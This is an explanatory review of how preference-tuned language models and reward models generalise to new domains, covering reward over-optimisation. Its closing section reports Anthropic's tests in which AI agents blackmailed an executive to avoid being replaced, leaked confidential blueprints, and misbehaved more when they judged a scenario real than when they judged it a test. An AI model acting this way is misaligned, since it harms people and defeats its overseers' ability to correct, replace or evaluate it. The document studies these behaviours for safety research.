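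The results may also depend on the judge. As a check, two people compared model summaries with the references for 25 inputs from each test set. On news, they preferred the RLHF and SFT summaries to the reference equally often, 30% of the time. GPT-4's figures were 24% for RLHF and 8% for SFT. With only 25 articles, either human figure could easily be off by 15 points or more, so the check does not rule out an advantage for RLHF on news. But GPT-4's verdicts, which the main comparison relies on, may overstate that advantage.

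### Five ways of learning from the same preferences

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) ran the most thorough version of the test so far in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They fine-tuned versions of two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, that had no chat training, and compared SFT, PPO, GRPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. DPO, KTO and ORPO learn from a fixed dataset. KTO uses single outputs marked desirable or undesirable. ORPO trains the model in one stage to imitate the preferred output, with a penalty for making the rejected one likely.

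The judge was GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it preferred Llama's summary to the human reference. All fine-tuning used only Reddit data.

| Training | Wins on Reddit | Wins on news | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.97% | 15.96% | 29.01 |
| SFT | 59.57% | 36.07% | 23.50 |
| DPO | 89.87% | 58.09% | 31.78 |
| KTO | 81.06% | 51.10% | 29.96 |
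| ORPO | 60.96% | 35.30% | 25.66 |
| PPO | 44.30% | 59.69% | −15.39 |
| GRPO | 62.57% | 58.78% | 3.79 |

The DPO and GRPO models do equally well on news, but DPO does 27 points better on Reddit, so its gap between Reddit and news is about eight times GRPO's. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO and the other fixed-dataset methods over-specialise in the source domain and that GRPO avoids this. On these figures, however, a developer who needed only news summaries would have no reason to prefer GRPO, and would choose DPO if they needed both kinds.

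The untuned model already did 29 points worse on news than on Reddit. DPO raised its win rate by 45 points on Reddit and 42 on news, so nearly all of the improvement carried over. ORPO's gap is smaller than DPO's, but ORPO did no better on news than SFT. PPO's gap is negative, partly because PPO made the model worse on Reddit than the SFT model it started from. The researchers partly attribute this to PPO's known instability, which may have made the model forget some of what it had learned about Reddit posts.

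To judge transfer, it is therefore more useful to compare the trained model with its own starting point, both tested on news, because the size of the gap between domains is not enough to establish success or failure. The two columns also compare the model's summaries with different references, a Reddit user's summary in one and a news outlet's highlights in the other. If the highlights are harder to beat, a gap will appear even when the model summarises both kinds of text equally well.

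The over-specialisation argument still has some support. Karouzos and colleagues reason that DPO trains repeatedly on the same pairs and so amplifies whatever separates the preferred summaries from the rejected ones, including habits peculiar to Reddit. GRPO instead trains on the policy's own outputs, which change as the policy changes. A second DPO version of Llama, also trained only on Reddit data, fits this account, with a win rate of 85% on Reddit and only 38% on news. The two versions differ in whether SFT came before DPO, so DPO's performance on news seems to depend heavily on the rest of the training procedure.

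The choice of starting model matters too. Untuned OLMo won 42% on Reddit and 39% on news, and GRPO on Reddit data raised these only to 51% and 43%. Llama improved much more on news, but it started at 16%, and some of the gain may have come from learning to write a proper summary. SFT on human summaries from both domains, without any preference data, brought Llama to 57% on news, about the same as DPO or GRPO trained on Reddit alone. Adding DPO on Reddit preferences after that SFT raised the figure to 68.5%, so the preferences provided something that the example news summaries had not.

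These results cover only English text and two fairly small models, and larger models may behave differently. No model was trained on news and tested on Reddit, so it is hard to tell how much of a drop comes from the change of domain and how much from news articles being harder to summarise.

### From engineering to cooking

Karouzos and colleagues also trained models on answers from the Reddit forum AskEngineers and tested them on questions from another Reddit forum, AskCulinary. This shift is smaller because both forums consist of questions and answers on the same site. Win rates in the two domains stayed within about 8 points of each other, and untuned Llama did better on cooking (61%) than on engineering (55%).

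The answers nevertheless differed in style. One question was why cooks put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey. Llama, after SFT and DPO on engineering answers, wrote about fat running off the pan, smoke and the risk of an oven fire. A version whose SFT data included cooking answers wrote about stock and gravy. An ordinary judge may find both answers helpful, so the researchers used a second judge, told to look for a professional culinary tone as well as useful information. Under this judge, the engineering-only models' win rates fell by 3.0 points for SFT and 3.8 for DPO.

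The researchers interpret the drop as a sign that the near-zero gaps partly reflect an insensitive judge. This is plausible, but an SFT model trained only on cooking answers lost 3.5 points under the same judge, so unfamiliarity with cooking cannot explain the whole loss. The second judge may give higher scores to a more professional tone than people use on the forum.

Question answering is also the only task on which the researchers compared the AI judge with people. Three volunteers per forum judged 60 pairs each, and the judge agreed with individual volunteers about 62% to 80% of the time. The volunteers agreed with one another 69% of the time on engineering and 77% on cooking. The researchers made no such comparison for summaries, where the methods differed most. Given how far GPT-4 and human raters differed in the small 2023 sample, relying on the exact win rates would be unwise.

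### From cybercrime to violence

For safety, the researchers trained on examples about cybercrime and tested on requests about violence and physical harm. The safety score is the percentage of replies that OpenAI's automated moderation system did not flag as unsafe. It does not measure usefulness, so a model that refused every request could score 100%.

Training on cybercrime barely improved replies about violence. Llama scored 32.9% on violence before tuning, about 40% after SFT on cybercrime examples, and 39.5% after GRPO with a reward model trained on cybercrime. Karouzos and colleagues take this to confirm that learning to refuse cybercrime requests does not transfer to violence. But GRPO raised the cybercrime score only from 38.4% to 43.9%, so the model had learned little about cybercrime safety that could have transferred.

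KTO gives a better test of transfer because it clearly improved results on cybercrime, the harm in the training data. OLMo trained with KTO, without SFT first, scored 74.5% on cybercrime, up from 35.9% before fine-tuning. Most of the improvement carried over to violence, which was absent from the training data, where the score rose from 48.2% to 76.5%. DPO on the same model, also without SFT, reached only 58.1% on violence. The researchers suggest that KTO may have benefited from labels that mark each reply separately as desirable or undesirable.

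### Labels made by a larger model

A developer who knows the new domain in advance can train on it directly, but may have no human preferences there. Karouzos and colleagues generated synthetic ones. For each news article, a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote up to three summaries. They paired each one with the original human reference and labelled the model's summary as preferred. Nobody compared the two, so the label rests on the assumption that the larger model always writes better. In a sample of 200 synthetic pairs, the AI judge agreed with the label for 96.5% of the news summaries.

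SFT on the synthetic news summaries raised Llama's win rate on news to 83.37%, far above that of any method that used only Reddit data. Adding DPO on the synthetic pairs lowered it to 78.50%, so the gain came from imitating the larger model rather than from preference training.

The researchers also had the larger model summarise Reddit posts, to test whether its skill or the news material was responsible. SFT on these summaries raised the news win rate from 36% to 44%, compared with 83% for synthetic news summaries. With DPO, the win rate was 63% for synthetic Reddit data and 78.5% for synthetic news data. The larger model's writing helped a little with both methods, but using news data helped much more.

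The method also needed surprisingly little data. With a tenth of the synthetic summaries, SFT's win rate on news was 83.68%, slightly higher than with all of them. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove, for a simplified reward model, a bound on generalisation error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the amount of training data, so four times as much data halves the bound. The proof requires the data to cover the relevant features, which is consistent with the idea that coverage can matter more than quantity. Even a large set of Reddit posts may not cover everything that makes a good news summary.

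The 83% figure measures how often the judge chose a summary over the human reference, but the synthetic pairs had labelled such references as the worse choice. The same judge also chose the larger model's summaries almost every time. The high win rate therefore shows that the smaller model had learned to write like the larger one, but it is weaker evidence that readers would prefer the result.

Synthetic labels worked well for safety too. On Llama, every method except PPO scored above 95% on violence after training on the larger model's replies. On OLMo, SFT on these replies scored 95.6% on violence, but adding DPO cut the score to 63.1%. KTO and ORPO caused no such drop. The preference stage can therefore undo safe behaviour learned by imitation, depending on the method and the model.

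### Better summaries that are more alike

Preference training tends to make a model's outputs more alike. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 Reddit posts and measured how much they varied in wording and meaning, and how much they contradicted one another. RLHF summaries varied much less than SFT summaries in wording and meaning, but there was no clear difference in contradictions. Summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike after RLHF.

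They concluded that current methods trade diversity for better generalisation. The loss of diversity matters for writing stories and for best-of-16, since choosing among sixteen near-copies gains little. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* adds that SFT and reward-based training affect diversity differently, depending on whether it is measured in the model's next-word predictions or its finished outputs.

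When Kirk and colleagues raised the KL penalty from 0.05 to as much as 1.0, the summaries became less varied and generally worse. Under the exact solution to the training objective, a heavier penalty would hold the policy closer to the more varied SFT model and so increase variety. PPO had therefore probably not come close to that solution, and developers cannot assume that a heavier penalty will restore variety.

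Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on news articles in much the same way. Their score for diversity of meaning is 1 minus the average similarity between 16 summaries of the same article, so 0 would mean that all 16 are alike. After training on Reddit data, SFT scored 0.46, GRPO 0.35, DPO 0.24 and PPO 0.21. GRPO, DPO and PPO had almost the same win rate on news, so methods that perform about equally well can lose different amounts of diversity. ORPO scored 0.32, which is also less diverse than SFT, but did no better than SFT on news.

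Some of the variety in the SFT summaries may not be worth keeping. Sixteen summaries of one article should mostly agree about what happened, and a model that hasn't learned to summarise news well will produce variation that isn't useful. SFT on human-written news summaries lowered the diversity score from 0.46 to 0.30 while raising the news win rate from 36% to 55%.

Synthetic labels had a much stronger effect. SFT, DPO and KTO on the synthetic news data each scored about 0.07 for diversity of meaning, and ORPO scored 0.08. SFT alone was enough to reduce diversity this far, so the likely cause is imitation of one larger model. The summaries also followed a template. Llama trained with DPO on synthetic data began summaries of articles about food fads, a Greek island and football technology with "The article discusses" and continued in much the same way each time. This pattern appeared in about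 10% of its summaries, close to the larger model's rate, but in only about 0.2% of the human references. A judge that reads one summary at a time cannot detect this repetition.

With the same synthetic data, GRPO had a win rate of 80% on news, about 3 points below SFT, but its diversity score was 0.25, more than three times SFT's. Karouzos and colleagues think GRPO kept more variety because it learns from summaries the smaller model writes itself, and because the KL penalty limits how far that model can move towards the larger model's template.

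## Reward models that score text unlike their training data

PPO, GRPO and best-of-16 all use a reward model's scores to steer a summariser, so their success on news depends partly on how well the reward model scores news summaries. The simplest check is an accuracy test, in which researchers count how often the reward model scores the preferred output higher across a fixed set of unfamiliar preference pairs. In a more demanding search test, a policy or best-of-n procedure looks for high-scoring outputs, and researchers then check whether those outputs are really better.

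A reward model can do well on the accuracy test and fail the search test, because rare errors barely lower its average accuracy but a search still finds them. In the kettle example, the starting model produces the strange reply one time in a thousand, and the reward model badly overrates it. Only about one random pair in 500 contains that reply, so if the reward model is right about everything else, its accuracy on random pairs is about 99.8%. Training with β at 0.5 nevertheless makes that reply about 96% of the policy's output. Tien and colleagues' robot arms failed for much the same reason, with reward models that were more than 92% accurate.

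### Scrambled prompts and scrambled responses

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, Pikus, LeVine and colleagues (2023) tested the accuracy of an open reward model while controlling the size of the shift. They used Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation data, where the prompt is a post and the response is a summary, and inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. The more words they changed, the less the text resembled the training data.

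Accuracy fell as the text became more scrambled, and scrambling the responses lowered it more than scrambling the prompts did. Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than the researchers expected. This is a concern because a reward model that makes little use of the post may recognize whether a summary reads well but not whether it is faithful to the post.

The researchers also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A calibrated model that is 80% confident in each of 100 comparisons gets about 80 right. Scrambling the prompts hardly affected calibration. When the responses were mildly scrambled, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident. When they were heavily scrambled, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original data. Good calibration is of little use at that point, because a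 model that gives each of two nonsensical summaries a 50% chance of being the better one is well calibrated but cannot help anyone choose. Mild shifts are more worrying, because a policy gradually moves away from familiar text during training and passes through the region where the reward model may be overconfident.

To flag unfamiliar text automatically, Pikus and colleagues borrowed a measure from image classification:

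energy = −log(exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The energy is high when the reward model gives both responses low scores, which the researchers treat as a sign that the text is unlike the training data. This measure detected scrambled responses more easily than scrambled prompts. But an over-optimised response has a very high score, so its energy is low and it would be classed as familiar. A developer could use the measure to catch garbled text, but it would be a poor defence against a policy that exploits the reward model.

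The study tested one reward model on one artificial kind of shift, random word changes, and the researchers do not claim that it represents all shifts. Random words rarely appear in real users' prompts or in the outputs of trained policies.

### The reward hidden in a DPO model

The formula behind DPO lets the trained policy also serve as a reward model. A developer can compare two replies by dividing each one's probability under the trained policy by its probability under the starting model. The reply with the higher ratio has the higher reward.

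In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared this implicit reward with ordinary reward models trained on the same preferences. They trained on one of three datasets and tested on that dataset and five others, using three language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. On new pairs from the training dataset, the two kinds of reward did about equally well, and the ordinary reward model was ahead in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, it was ahead in over 90%. The gap was modest, with the implicit reward's accuracy dropping by 3% on average and 7% at most.

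They also tested two kinds of shift separately. In one experiment they trained on Reddit summaries and tested on news summaries, which changes the prompts. In another they kept the prompts and had a different model write the responses. The ordinary reward model did better than DPO in both. One conjecture they mention is that telling a good response from a bad one is easier than learning to write a good one, and DPO has to learn to judge responses by learning to write them.

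These results measure how well DPO models judge text, not how well they write in new domains. In Karouzos and colleagues' experiments, nearly all of the improvement from DPO on Reddit carried over to news. The weakness in judging matters most when a developer uses the implicit reward to label new data. In iterative DPO, the policy generates replies, a reward model picks the better and worse ones, and DPO runs again on the new pairs. Lin and colleagues tried this with a 2-billion-parameter model whose replies beat GPT-4's 10.1% of the time after ordinary DPO. Two further rounds raised the figure to 13.9% with an ordinary reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

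### From one preference dataset to another

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the labels are also imperfect. They studied weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels the data for a larger one. Researchers use this as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The small model learned from a dataset's own labels, then labelled more pairs from the same dataset to train the large model. Both models then judged pairs from other datasets with the same broad aim, either helpfulness or harmlessness.

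The table shows accuracy for Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences about helpfulness. The teacher has 1 billion parameters and the other models have 8 billion.

| Reward model trained on HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher, dataset's labels | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Large student, teacher's labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
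| Large student with anchoring | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Large model, dataset's labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

On Anthropic Helpful, the ordinary student did barely better than chance. A large model trained on that dataset's own labels got 72.6% of the pairs right, so better accuracy was possible.

Across both model families and all six datasets, the ordinary student beat its teacher in 22 of 24 cross-dataset tests, so the paper's title is too strong in suggesting that the student's advantage disappears on other datasets. On average, however, the student was 6.4 points less accurate than a large model trained on the target dataset's own labels. A large model trained on the source dataset's own labels was 5.2 points less accurate than that same model, so the teacher's mistakes account for only about 1.2 points of the student's gap and the change of dataset accounts for the rest.

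Some of those 5.2 points may reflect disagreement between the datasets rather than reward model errors. Preferred responses average 389 tokens (words or pieces of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, while people labelled the other two helpfulness datasets. If two groups of annotators would choose differently between the same two replies, no single set of scores can match both. Le and colleagues note that prompts, response styles and labelling rules all change together in their tests, so the results cannot show whether the reward model generalises badly or the datasets disagree.

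#### Anchoring the reward model

Their remedy is a form of regularisation, which means adding a cost that discourages the model from fitting its training data too closely. Fine-tuning on one dataset can overwrite general features that the model learned from web text. Le and colleagues therefore keep a frozen copy of the original model and compare its internal activations with the student's as both read the same response. The training loss becomes

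preference loss + λ × average squared difference in activations

where λ sets the strength of the cost. It resembles the KL penalty, except that it restrains the reward model and acts on internal activations, not on the policy's output probabilities.

Anchoring reduced the average shortfall from 6.4 points to 5.5, about the same as a large model's shortfall with the source dataset's own labels. It therefore removed most of the harm from the teacher's mistakes but did little about the change of dataset. Training took about 14% longer with anchoring. The anchored reward models also beat ordinary students by 2.2 points on average at picking the best of four responses to UltraFeedback prompts. This tested them under a small amount of search, but no policy was trained on their scores. Anchoring did not always help. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 got 56.8% of Anthropic Helpful pairs right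 with anchoring, while its teacher and the ordinary student each got about 59.4%.

### Who wrote the reply, and who rated it

A reward model may transfer badly because it has learned facts about how researchers built its dataset. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model separately on 25 overlapping subsets of each of two human preference datasets. Each pair appeared in 20 subsets and was absent from five. They measured memorisation of a pair as the average probability of the correct answer from models trained on it, minus the average from models that were not. Averages of 95% and 60%, for example, would give a score of 0.35. They then looked for features of the pairs that predicted the scores.

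In PRISM, a dataset that contains replies from 21 language models, the strongest predictor of whether a reward model memorised a comparison was which models wrote the two replies. The reward models did not receive this information, but each language model has a recognisable style. The reward models favoured the styles of models that people generally liked, and they memorised the cases where an annotator preferred a less popular model's reply. They often got such cases wrong when the cases were not in the training data.

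This shortcut works well on held-out pairs from the same 21 models, so it would improve a reward model's result on an ordinary accuracy test. That result would not justify using the shortcut to score a new policy. A policy could raise its score by imitating a favoured model's style without answering better, though Verhoeven and colleagues did not train a policy to test this.

The second dataset uses replies from a single model for each question, so the reward models could not rely on which model wrote a reply. The annotator's education group was one of the strongest predictors in this dataset. Pairs from people with at most a secondary education were much harder to predict when that group was absent from the training data. Verhoeven and colleagues found that the group did not differ from the others in English proficiency or topics, but nearly all of its members had joined in a second wave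 of recruitment. They suggest that the reward models were memorising traces of how the data was collected.

The reward models also memorised pairs where one reply was clearly better, even though these pairs least need memorising. The Bradley-Terry loss encourages this because it keeps falling as the gap between the two replies' scores widens. On unseen pairs, the models relied on simple rules, such as favouring longer replies and replies that comply with the request. They had to memorise exceptions to these rules, including cases where an annotator preferred a refusal.

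All of these findings are associations. The features explained between a third and two thirds of the variation in the measurements. Each pair's score is noisy because the pair was held out only five times. A smaller repeat with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

### When the right answer depends on who is asking

A reward model with a fixed preference, such as for long replies, causes trouble when users want different things. Zhou and Li (2026) test for this problem in *RMGAP*. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four replies that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and organisation, and four prompts that each made a different reply the right one. In a task about the meaning of "armed robbery", a prompt asking for a precise legal definition called for a terse, formal reply, while one asking for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop called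 for a long, casual one.

Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models, including ordinary ones, DPO models used through their implicit reward, and language models asked to judge. The table shows how often four of these models preferred the right reply to one other reply, and how often they ranked it first among four replies.

| Reward model | Right reply beats one other | Right reply ranked first of four |
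|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, asked to rank all four | 69.8% | 49.3% |
| Tulu 3 reward model (8B) | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Tulu 3 DPO model (8B) | 55.4% | 31.1% |

The reward model that did best on pairs misjudged 30% of them, and no model ranked the right reply first out of four even half the time. Adding candidates makes the task harder because a single overrated reply can outrank the right one. If errors on the three comparisons were independent, 70% accuracy on pairs would mean success on about 34% of tasks. The actual figure is 49%, so the errors cluster on certain tasks. During training, a policy generates far more than four replies per prompt, which gives the reward model many more chances to overrate one.

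Qwen3-235B has about 30 times as many parameters as Skywork's reward model but almost the same accuracy. When Zhou and Li reworded a prompt in three ways without changing its meaning, Skywork's model gave the same ranking of the replies 58% of the time, while Qwen3-235B did so only 16% of the time. The results for the two Tulu models are consistent with the findings of Lin and colleagues, since the DPO model was clearly worse at judging replies.

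Language models wrote the prompts and the replies, so real users might disagree with some of the "right" answers. People checked a random fifth of the tasks. Zhou and Li did not train policies on these reward models, and they caution that better benchmark scores may not produce better policies.

### What happens when a policy searches for high scores

The classic search test is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023, first released in 2022). Asking people to judge a policy at every stage of training would be very expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of replies, then optimised against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The gold model serves the same purpose as the hidden score of an Atari game.

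The proxy's score kept rising while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy

R is the improvement in true reward over the starting policy, a is the rate of improvement at the start, and b measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, R peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, and at d = 10 the policy is no better than at the start.

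Best-of-n moves along this curve very slowly as n grows. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, assuming no two replies have the same score. With 16 samples, d is about 1.35 and R about 1.17 in this example. Reaching the peak would take about 200 billion samples, which is impractical. A less accurate proxy, with a larger b, would put the peak at a smaller d.

Reinforcement learning can go much further from the starting policy than best-of-n. Its gold score followed a slightly different curve, R(d) = d(α − β log d), where α and β are fitted constants and β is not the weight of the KL penalty. On this curve, the gold score returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, so KL divergence is not a reliable way to compare the two methods. The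 relationship between proxy and gold scores was similar for both.

Gao and colleagues also found, less intuitively, that larger policies gained less from optimisation than smaller ones and over-optimised by about the same amount. At a given distance from the starting policy, the KL penalty raised the proxy's score but brought no measurable gain in gold score. On this evidence, a developer could do as well by stopping training early. The result may not apply everywhere, since image generators trained with Flow-GRPO reached similar scores with much less damage when they had a suitable penalty.

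A gold reward model does not reproduce human annotators' fatigue or disagreement, and because it is also a learned model, it may share blind spots with the proxies. The exact position of the peak is therefore weak evidence about systems trained on people's judgements. The shape of the curve is more useful, particularly because a, b and their counterparts for reinforcement learning changed smoothly with the size of the reward model.

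#### Later measurements

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO over-optimises even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. The researchers trained policies with DPO and similar methods and used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score. Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from their starting models. The curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a simple quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for reply length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

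*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added the number of preference labels to the law. It used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The resulting formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance, and it also held for noisy labels, different model sizes and more than one method of optimisation. Gao and colleagues had also varied the amount of data, but including it directly in the law can help a developer judge how much more optimisation a larger set of labels would support, although the law still depends on a gold model.

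### A bound on how misleading the score can be

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, approach the same problem mathematically. Their theorem limits the gap between the performance that a developer measures with the learned reward and the performance that the true reward would give. With high probability,

gap ≤ sampling error + C × √L + clipping error

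L is the reward model's average squared error on the kind of data it was trained on. C measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from that data. Each output has a ratio, which is its probability under the policy divided by its probability in the reward model's training data. C is the square root of the average squared ratio, taken over the training data. It equals 1 when the two distributions match, and grows quickly when the policy often produces outputs that were rare in training.

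The middle term follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The average error on the policy's outputs equals the average of ratio × error over the training data, and this average is at most the root-mean-square ratio, C, times the root-mean-square error, √L.

The strange reply shows how much C can matter. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, as the theorem requires, and the reward model overrates the strange reply by 1 point but scores everything else correctly. The reply makes up a thousandth of the training data, so L is 0.001 and √L is about 0.03, which makes the reward model look excellent. If training raises the reply to 96% of the policy's output, C is about 30. C√L is then about 0.96, the same as the true average error, so the middle term is exact in this case.

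Sampling error comes from evaluating the policy on a limited number of prompts and replies. It shrinks as these increase, but the reward model's error does not, so a developer cannot detect that the reward model is wrong by running a larger evaluation with the same model. Clipping error comes from capping extreme values in the estimate of the KL penalty, a common shortcut. A tight cap reduces random noise but changes the objective, and more data does not correct that change.

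Li, Yi and colleagues' bound, discussed with the news summaries, assumes a linear reward model and an exact KL penalty. Tang and colleagues need neither assumption, but they do require that C is finite and that the policy never produces an output that had zero probability in the reward model's training data. They also treat L as known to be bounded, although developers normally cannot measure it because preference labels do not reveal the true reward. Their theorem is therefore more useful as a guide than as a guarantee that a developer could calculate for a real system. The paper proves the theorem but does not test it experimentally.

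A large C can come from a change in prompts, a change in replies, or both. One factor measures each change, and C is at most the product of the two. If each factor is 3, the reward model's error can grow up to ninefold. Labelling pairs of replies to new users' prompts reduces the first factor. Labelling the current policy's replies reduces the second, which agrees with Christiano and colleagues' results in Pong.

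### Training for the worst nearby mix of data

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training data. Distributionally robust training instead minimises the average loss under the worst reweighting of that data within a chosen distance of the original. It is meant for developers who expect the mix of inputs to change but do not know how.

Suppose 90% of the training pairs concern chat and 10% concern code. Reward model A has a loss of 0.30 on chat and 1.00 on code, and model B has 0.35 and 0.60. Their average losses are 0.370 and 0.375, so ordinary training slightly favours A, even though it is much worse at code. If the share of code can rise to 30%, their worst-case average losses are 0.510 and 0.425. Robust training minimises the worst-case average, so it favours B, despite B's slightly higher loss on chat.

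With the same measure of distance that Tang and colleagues use in C, the worst case has a simple form:

worst-case loss = average loss + √(ρ × variance of the loss)

Here ρ = C² − 1 is the size of the allowed shift, about 0.44 in the example. The formula holds as long as no pair needs a negative weight. Robust training therefore penalises a reward model whose errors are concentrated in one part of the data, even if that part is small.

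Robust training can conflict with protection against wrong labels. A mislabelled pair usually has a high loss, so the method may give it extra weight, whereas filters such as RIME discard labels with high loss. A developer with many careless annotators would need to deal with the bad labels first, or reweight whole groups of data instead of single pairs. If an output appears in no training pair, every reweighting gives it a weight of zero, so only new labels can correct its score.

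## Assistants trained on chat and tested as tool-using agents

A chat assistant only writes text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent can also call tools, functions that let it send an email, run code or move money. A tool call is still text the model writes, in a fixed format that a program reads and carries out. Good behaviour learned from chat might therefore carry over, even though chat annotators never judged such actions.

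### A dilemma in a fictional office

In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tested 16 models from several developers in invented workplaces. The model played "Alex", an AI that could read a company's email and send messages without approval. In the main scenario, its instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. The emails revealed that the company was moving away from that goal, and that an executive called Kyle would replace Alex later that day with a system with different goals. They also revealed that Kyle was having an affair. Nobody asked the model to do anything harmful. Anthropic counted how often the model used the affair to blackmail Kyle. It used the term "agentic misalignment" for cases like this, in which a model chooses a harmful action to reach a goal.

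Over 100 runs each, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80%, GPT-4o in 15%, and Llama 4 Maverick in none. When Alex had no special goal and the replacement system had the same goals as Alex, Opus 4 still blackmailed Kyle in 86% of runs, but GPT-4.1 never did. In another scenario, the model kept its job but disagreed with the company's new direction, and a rival firm asked it for secret defence blueprints. Every model leaked them, at rates from 4% to 100%. With no threat and no conflict of goals, the models still had the opportunity to do harm, but the only harmful act was a single leak by Llama 4 Maverick.

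Direct orders not to use personal affairs as leverage or to leak confidential information helped only partly, cutting Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37% and its leaking rate from 96% to 75%.

These percentages do not estimate how often agents misbehave at work, because Anthropic repeatedly revised the prompts to make two of its own models misbehave more and removed honest ways for the model to reach its goal. The prompts also mentioned the affair close to the shutdown notice, which may have suggested to the models that they were meant to use it. At the time, Anthropic knew of no real cases of such misbehavior.

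The models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic told Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in an evaluation. The model blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. A model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour, but the gap means that a low blackmail rate in an obvious test is weak evidence that the model would behave well in real use.

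### Three explanations for the failure

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated the cause for Anthropic. They considered three explanations for the Claude 4 models' behaviour:

- The training meant to shape the models' behaviour had accidentally encouraged blackmail.
- Other parts of training, such as those that build capabilities, had generalised badly.
- Safety training had a gap, so the models fell back on patterns from their original training on web text.

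Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 schemed in the office scenario largely because of the gap between its chat training and the agentic test. The vast majority of its training in being helpful, honest and harmless was standard chat-based RLHF with no agentic tool use. They think the model treats the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as science fiction often would, with a scheming AI.

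Two experiments support the idea that the models were falling back on web text. In a test where the AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was named "Claude" than when it had another name, though even as "Claude" it often misbehaved. Safety training seems to have been partly tied to the Claude character, and the office tests had renamed the model Alex. The researchers also took a model trained only on web text, trained it further on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems, and then gave it the same chat training as a comparison model. It misbehaved significantly less than the comparison model, although the stories were not about blackmail.

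A third experiment tested whether reinforcement learning was making misalignment worse. The researchers trained several versions of a smaller Claude model on harmlessness tasks, and misalignment fell during training, even in the version with no special preparation. They take this as evidence against both alternatives to the gap as an explanation. The result counts against the idea that harmlessness training encouraged blackmail, but it is weak evidence about capability training, because the researchers deliberately chose the tasks most likely to reduce misalignment.

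Other training data can cause this kind of failure. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic tool-use transcripts raised its rate of leaking secrets from 4.6% to about 24%, and filtering the transcripts did not meaningfully lower the rate. The effect was narrow, since blackmail stayed below 3%. The result does not show that anything similar happened to Claude 4, but capability training remains a possible contributor. A successful remedy does not establish the cause either, because better safety data might suppress the behavior whatever its source.

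### Good actions, good reasons and good advice

The researchers first tried training on data that resembled the tests. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios like the office dilemma, used an AI judge to select about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the harmful option, and used these for SFT. The table gives the average rate of misaligned behaviour across three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

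| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens of data | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, good actions | about 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, good actions with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Near-copies with reasons, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Chat advice on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on ten thousand examples of the right action in situations similar to the tested ones reduced misbehaviour by only a third. Selecting transcripts by their scores from Anthropic's preference model, the reward model it used for RLHF, worked even worse than selecting them with the AI judge. Kutasov and colleagues believe that the preference model was poorly calibrated about good behaviour in such settings, which is consistent with other reward models' drop in accuracy on unfamiliar text. If they are right,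 more RLHF on agentic tasks with the same reward model might not have fixed the problem, because the reward would have been unreliable on those tasks.

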